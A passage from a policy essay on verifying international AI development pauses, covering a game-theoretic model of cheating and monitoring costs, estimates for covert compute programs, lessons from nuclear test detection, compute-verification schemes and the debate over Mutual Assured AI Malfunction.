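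Gan then asks whether monitoring could deter cheating at a price both countries would pay. In the main example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheater caught in time ends up in an open race. If the chance of that is p, cheating is worth

1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p),

which equals the 2.5 from complying when p is about 32 percent. Deterrence therefore takes much less than certain detection, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The most that either country would pay for monitoring buys only about a 49 percent chance of timely detection at the start. A 95 percent chance would cost about four and a half times as much. Governments that thought a single success could be catastrophic would presumably pay more than they do in this example.

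As the catch-up time shrinks, monitors have to work faster to keep the same chance of success, which costs more. The cost exceeds what the countries gain from the pause once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Gan's other cases show what moves that date:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
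| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never worth it |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't copy | never worth it |

These dates are illustrative. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project example, and chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs himself. In the model, there are no false alarms and a timely response always works. Being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss, even if the former leader could soon regain the lead.

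The leader also has to be willing to respond. The AI Futures Project's example implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that risk, Gan finds that the leader would rather stay paused than restart, so threatening to restart deters nobody until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Under these assumptions, the agreement is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

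The shrinking window depends most on the assumption that a cheater can secretly use its whole national AI program, including the computing power added during the pause. That assumption could fit a country that misuses its declared data centers. It fits a hidden site poorly if the agreement counts every new chip, because the site would be limited to the chips it already had, though better training methods could still speed up its training.

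The 2015 deal with Iran suggests limiting the follower's research capacity as a remedy. The deal kept breakout time at about a year by limiting the centrifuges and uranium that Iran could lawfully have, and breakout time fell sharply after those limits were gone. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would stay the same during a pause if its research capacity didn't grow. The *AI 2040* plan instead lets computing power grow and includes a five-year pause, far longer than the agreement lasts in any of the cases above.

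### Why another estimate exceeds a decade

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a state that hid 1.5 percent of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. Gan's follower needs a year or less, but the state and the follower have different amounts of compute and different goals.

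The follower in Gan's model uses its whole program, not a small hidden part of it. Using only a hidden part would delay it less than one might expect, because its own research is weak and it catches up mainly by copying. In Gan's calibration, that research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. If the follower could use only a hundredth of its own compute, its research would run at a tenth of the speed. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of about 28 months instead of 12, provided that copying continues at the same rate.

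The goal makes a bigger difference. Gan's follower only has to reach a level the leader has already reached, so it has plenty to copy, while the AI Futures Project's covert program has to go well beyond what anyone has built. In Gan's own results, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader. But it would fail if its goal were to be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the leader restarts on schedule and still builds it first.

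How long a covert project would take depends on how much a shortage of computing power slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold reduction in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Under Gan's square-root rule, the same reduction makes research only about 3.2 times slower. The table applies both estimates to progress that would take a leading project 18 months. It extends them beyond a tenfold reduction and assumes that the covert project gets no more chips and copies nothing.

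| Covert project's compute compared with the leading project's | Gan's rule | AI Futures Project, low estimate | Best guess | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One twentieth | 7 years | 8 years | 15 years | 22 years |
| One hundredth | 15 years | 18 years | 54 years | 96 years |

If the leading project had a fifth of the world's computing power, a covert program with 1 percent of the world's total would have one twentieth as much as that project. The best guess would still be more than a decade, but the low estimate would not.

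A breakthrough in training methods could shorten all of these times. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario warns that the American and Chinese governments could then each cheat without the other knowing.

By the scenario's estimate, a covert project has less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough, which is too low for a government to find it worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might still gain from joining the agreement and cheating, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the secret project failed.

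Investigators need to be much better at finding hidden projects if the shorter estimate is right. If they have a 20 percent chance of finding a project each year, they have an 89 percent chance of finding it within a decade. Gan's model allows them only 5.74 months after two years of compliance, which would give them about a 10 percent chance of finding it in time, even if they needed no time to respond.

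## What counts as proof without a test explosion

Governments also lose time arguing about what the evidence means. A nuclear test can end that argument because it gives off signals that other countries can measure. No step in training or using an AI model provides similar proof. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because states can build bombs without testing them, and small tests leave some doubt.

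### What a nuclear test gives away

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and did not announce it. Five days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on a paper filter. The filter gave 85 counts a minute, above the alarm level of 50. That reading alone was weak evidence of a bomb, since all 111 earlier alarms had had natural causes. Further flights collected stronger samples, and Navy chemists found fission products, the fragments of split atoms, in Alaskan rainwater.

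Fission products decay at different known rates, so their proportions show when they formed. The ones detected had all formed at about the same moment in late August. This didn't fit some officials' suggestion that a Soviet reactor had blown up, because a reactor makes fission products over months. President Truman announced the explosion 25 days later, on September 23.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring body, the CTBTO, operates 307 of a planned 337 facilities, which record seismic waves, sound in the ocean, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases (CTBTO, 2026). According to an earlier CTBTO statement (2026), the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

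Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes outward in every direction while an earthquake makes two masses of rock slide past each other. They need radioactive material to confirm that the explosion was nuclear, but it doesn't always escape from underground. The monitoring network picked up radioactive xenon 55 days after North Korea's February 2013 test, but found none after the 2009 test.

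Below 500 tonnes the evidence gets much weaker. In February 2026 the United States released details of what it says was a secret Chinese nuclear test at Lop Nur on June 22, 2020. China denies the accusation. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away, recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. An American official saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that monitors nuclear tests, agreed that the wave pattern fit an explosion, but thought that a weak signal at a single station could still have a natural cause. CTBTO found two tiny events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no seismic event at the site in the databases it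 searched.

A common formula for explosions in hard rock shows how small the event was:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. American officials accuse China of muffling its tests in underground cavities. Muffling can weaken the signal so much that an explosion of a few hundred tonnes would register at the same magnitude.

The treaty allows on-site inspections that might settle such a dispute, but only once it is in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that the United States has pressed China on the subject in confidential talks and proposed new radiation and seismic sensors. On September 30, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to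 The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

Although this signal was inconclusive, Norwegian seismologists could examine it without relying on American intelligence. An accusation of a secret training run might rest entirely on an informant or an intercepted message that no outsider could check.

### Bombs without tests

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never admitted it. All except Israel and South Africa have carried out confirmed tests.

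The Hiroshima bomb worked by firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Its designers trusted this method enough to use the bomb without a full test. In July 1945, the United States tested the more complicated plutonium design. South Africa used the simpler method for its six bombs. It prepared a test site but never carried out a confirmed nuclear test.

Tests can also come late. In October 1990 the American president could no longer certify to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device, but Pakistan did not test one until 1998. A government that insisted on a test as proof would have missed South Africa's bombs entirely and Pakistan's for about eight years.

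Without a test, the best proof of a bomb program is usually undeclared plutonium or enriched uranium. Undeclared AI chips would be comparable evidence only if an agreement required states to declare them.

### What could play this part for AI

Rehman doubts that rivals would recognize superintelligence in time. Several kinds of evidence might help them, or at least show that someone had broken an agreement:

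| Evidence | When it would appear | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Records from inside a cluster | during the training run, if monitoring is already in place | faulty equipment, lost data |
| A released or leaked model | after training, if ever | training before the agreement, copying from a foreign model |
| Unexplained feats in cyber operations | after the model is in use, if the victims notice | skilled people, a lawful or stolen model |
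| Sudden economic or military gains | probably months or years after training | ordinary investment, lawful AI |

A leaked model would be the most useful of the three kinds of evidence that don't require access to the cluster. Outsiders could test its abilities and look for signs of when it was trained. If it could answer questions about events after the agreement took effect, someone must have trained it on later text, though possibly only in a small update to an older model.

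Outsiders could also count its parameters, but this would not tell them how much computation had gone into it. A standard approximation is

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a leaked model uses 100 billion parameters for every token. Training it on more than about 1.7 trillion tokens would have exceeded the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Some companies have trained models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would put this one at about nine times the limit. But the model's files don't record how many tokens it was trained on. Good performance is not a reliable guide to the number, because a developer with better methods or a stronger model to copy from needs fewer tokens to get the same performance. The files may not show who trained the model either.

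Cyber operations are harder to interpret. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, had been in use for at least a year when a security company found it in 2010, and no government has officially admitted making it. Investigators who traced an unusual attack to a country would still have to work out whether people, a lawful AI model or a forbidden one had planned it.

A state might also avoid using its model in ways that others would notice. In the Second World War, Britain read German messages sent with the Enigma cipher machine. Before attacking a convoy, it often sent a plane over so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. The codebreaking became widely known only in the 1970s.

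The difference between these clues and the debris of a nuclear explosion is a matter of probability. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has a covert AI program, and then sees a remarkable cyberattack. If the chance of such an attack is 30 percent with a covert program and 10 percent without one, the probability of a program rises to

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 14 percent.

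Now suppose we suspect a rival of secretly testing a bomb, again with a starting probability of 5 percent, and aircraft find fresh fission products that all formed at the same moment. If the chance of finding them is 90 percent after a test and 0.01 percent otherwise, the probability of a test rises to 99.8 percent. These inputs are invented, but the fission products are strong evidence because almost nothing else produces that pattern. Clever cyberattacks and fast economic growth are weaker evidence of covert AI development because they have many other possible causes.

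### From a data center to forbidden work

A foreign government may be able to identify a data center from satellite images and estimate its power use. To prove that the data center broke a limit on training, the government would have to show that the building holds AI chips, that the chips were training a model rather than serving customers, and that the training run was larger than the agreement allowed. Evidence gathered from outside the building can help show the first, but usually not the other two. An informant might supply the missing evidence, but other governments would have to trust the informant.

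Inspectors have solved a similar problem with missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. It carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. This worked because the inspectors could get close to the missiles and any trained expert could check the measurement.

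Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Researchers try to predict what a model will do by studying its inner workings, but AI experts don't yet generally accept the results. This is a serious objection to limits on what a model can do, but a less serious one to limits on the size of training runs, because inspectors can measure the number of chips and the traffic between them.

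Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access. But an inspector who arrives after a training run may find only chips and records that the owner may have falsified. Reliable proof therefore depends on equipment that records training as it happens.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a system that uses network taps and cryptographic commitments, as earlier proposals do. Inspectors would check randomly chosen parts of the record, for instance by rerunning the declared computation to see whether the results match.

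A mismatch shows something is wrong with the record but doesn't show what the chips were doing instead. The online post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that the cause could be cheating, a flaw in the checking software, or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. If inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, false alarms would quickly destroy the agreement, but if they accepted every excuse, a cheater could blame its equipment. The post recommends that both sides test the system beforehand so they know which errors to expect.

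Knowing the normal error rate would make it much easier for inspectors to tell cheating from faults. Suppose honest work produces one mismatch in 10,000 checks. In 1,000 checks, inspectors would expect 0.1 mismatches from faults, while a forbidden run that used 2 percent of the computing would add about 20, too many to plausibly blame on faults. A run that used only 0.1 percent would add about one, which the owner could call a fault. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 0.1 percent is only 100 chips, but in a year they could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. With 10,000 checks, inspectors would expect about ten mismatches from this smaller run and one from faults, which would be much harder to explain away. All this assumes that the site is declared and that the taps record everything.

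In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of the *AI 2040* plan, Friedman doubts that better equipment can remove the need for trust. He argues that the parties would still have to trust the original declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and whoever settles disputes. Governments could agree on some of these before a crisis, including how many mismatches count as a violation. They would then have less to argue about later, though a state could still reject the finding.

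### Missed programs and false accusations

Governments can miss a real program or accuse a state that has none, as American officials may have done when they ordered the bombing of Al-Shifa. Any rule for deciding when to act trades one error against the other.

Suppose failing to respond to a real program would cost M, and attacking an innocent country would cost F. If the probability of a program is p, an attack has the lower expected cost when

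p > F / (F + M).

If missing a program does nine times as much harm as attacking by mistake, a government should attack once the probability that a program exists passes 10 percent. The cyberattack in the earlier example would be enough evidence, even though about six in seven attacks on such evidence would hit an innocent country. If missing a program does 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and the government would attack on its initial suspicion alone.

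The formula leaves out retaliation and the chance that an attack fails, but it shows why officials who think superintelligence could end their country's independence may act on poor evidence. It also shows why governments can reasonably request an inspection on weaker evidence than they would need for an air strike, since an inspection harms an innocent country much less.

### Deterrence by sabotage

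Some strategists expect governments to stop dangerous AI projects by force, with or without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, which should deter it from trying.

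Hendrycks and his coauthors describe a series of increasingly severe actions a government could take against a rival's AI project. It would start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, bomb the data center, or finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the superpowers are already exposed to such attacks, because large data centers are so hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

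Secret sabotage requires a lower standard of proof than enforcing a treaty does. A government has to persuade others before it can get sanctions or an inspection, but it can corrupt a rival's training run once it has convinced itself, so fewer people get a chance to catch a mistake.

Jason Ross Arnold objects that governments can't see enough of each other's progress for this to work. His essay, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons:

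- Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm or a better way to learn from data may matter as much.
- A breakthrough may come too quickly for anyone to confirm it and respond.
- Many companies develop AI at many sites, which stretches intelligence agencies thin.
- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, and a government that watches a rival's research can also steal it.

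Arnold gives the example of a Chinese purchase of advanced chips for a national cloud service, which Washington might mistake for a race to superintelligence. American spies could also miss a powerful new model design. If each side knows that the other may strike on suspicion, it has a reason to strike first. He also cites Washington's surprise at DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, although DeepSeek had published a detailed report on the model R1 was built on a few weeks earlier.

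Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility could lead to premature attacks, but reply that it makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. In their view, MAIM reduces the danger because governments would tell each other what they might attack, and the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept inspections. They propose fully autonomous AI research as one activity that should provoke a response. Critics fear that such research could produce superintelligence within weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years in most projections.

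This is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that governments could see enough to make the right decision. Autonomous research would be especially hard to recognize from outside, since its data centers may look like any others. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal's red lines, the actions that would trigger sabotage, are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack.

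Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines can be vague. They say that American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has shut down the American power grid. But the victims of a blackout know it has happened. With covert AI research, a government might be unsure both where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

If MAIM leads states to accept inspections, governments would have better evidence than spies alone could provide. Without inspections, its advocates depend on the same intelligence agencies as everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may work against known companies whose staff carry phones, but not against a project nobody has identified.

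The *AI 2040* plan would have each side build data centers where the other could destroy them. Friedman says China's would be in Canada and the United States' in Mongolia. He objects that a false alarm could lead a government to destroy or seize these sites quickly, for fear of losing its chance. Each side would at least know where these data centers were, which it would not know about the other's covert ones.

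### Officials who prefer another explanation

Even good evidence can fail to persuade officials who would rather not act on it. On September 22, 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, the pattern that a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere makes. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel. A confirmed test would have forced President Carter to confront one or both of them while he was trying to win support for an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. His administration appointed a panel of scientists, which concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion and suggested that a small meteoroid might have struck the satellite. Many intelligence analysts disagreed. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb, but his government never said so publicly.

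Officials with evidence of a covert AI program would have similar reasons for caution. If they accepted it, they might have to end an agreement they had negotiated, restart a dangerous race or bomb another country's data center. They could instead say that the chips served customers, that the informant had a grudge or that the records contained an error, and they might be right. Accusers have motives as well. China says the United States invented the Lop Nur accusation as an excuse to resume its own nuclear tests.

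In 1949, Truman's evidence of a Soviet atomic test included dated fission products and the signed conclusions of his scientific advisers. This was much better evidence than anyone is likely to have about a secret AI model. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in 1951. Yet in January 1953, a few days after leaving office, Truman told a reporter that he was not convinced the Soviet Union had a working atomic bomb.
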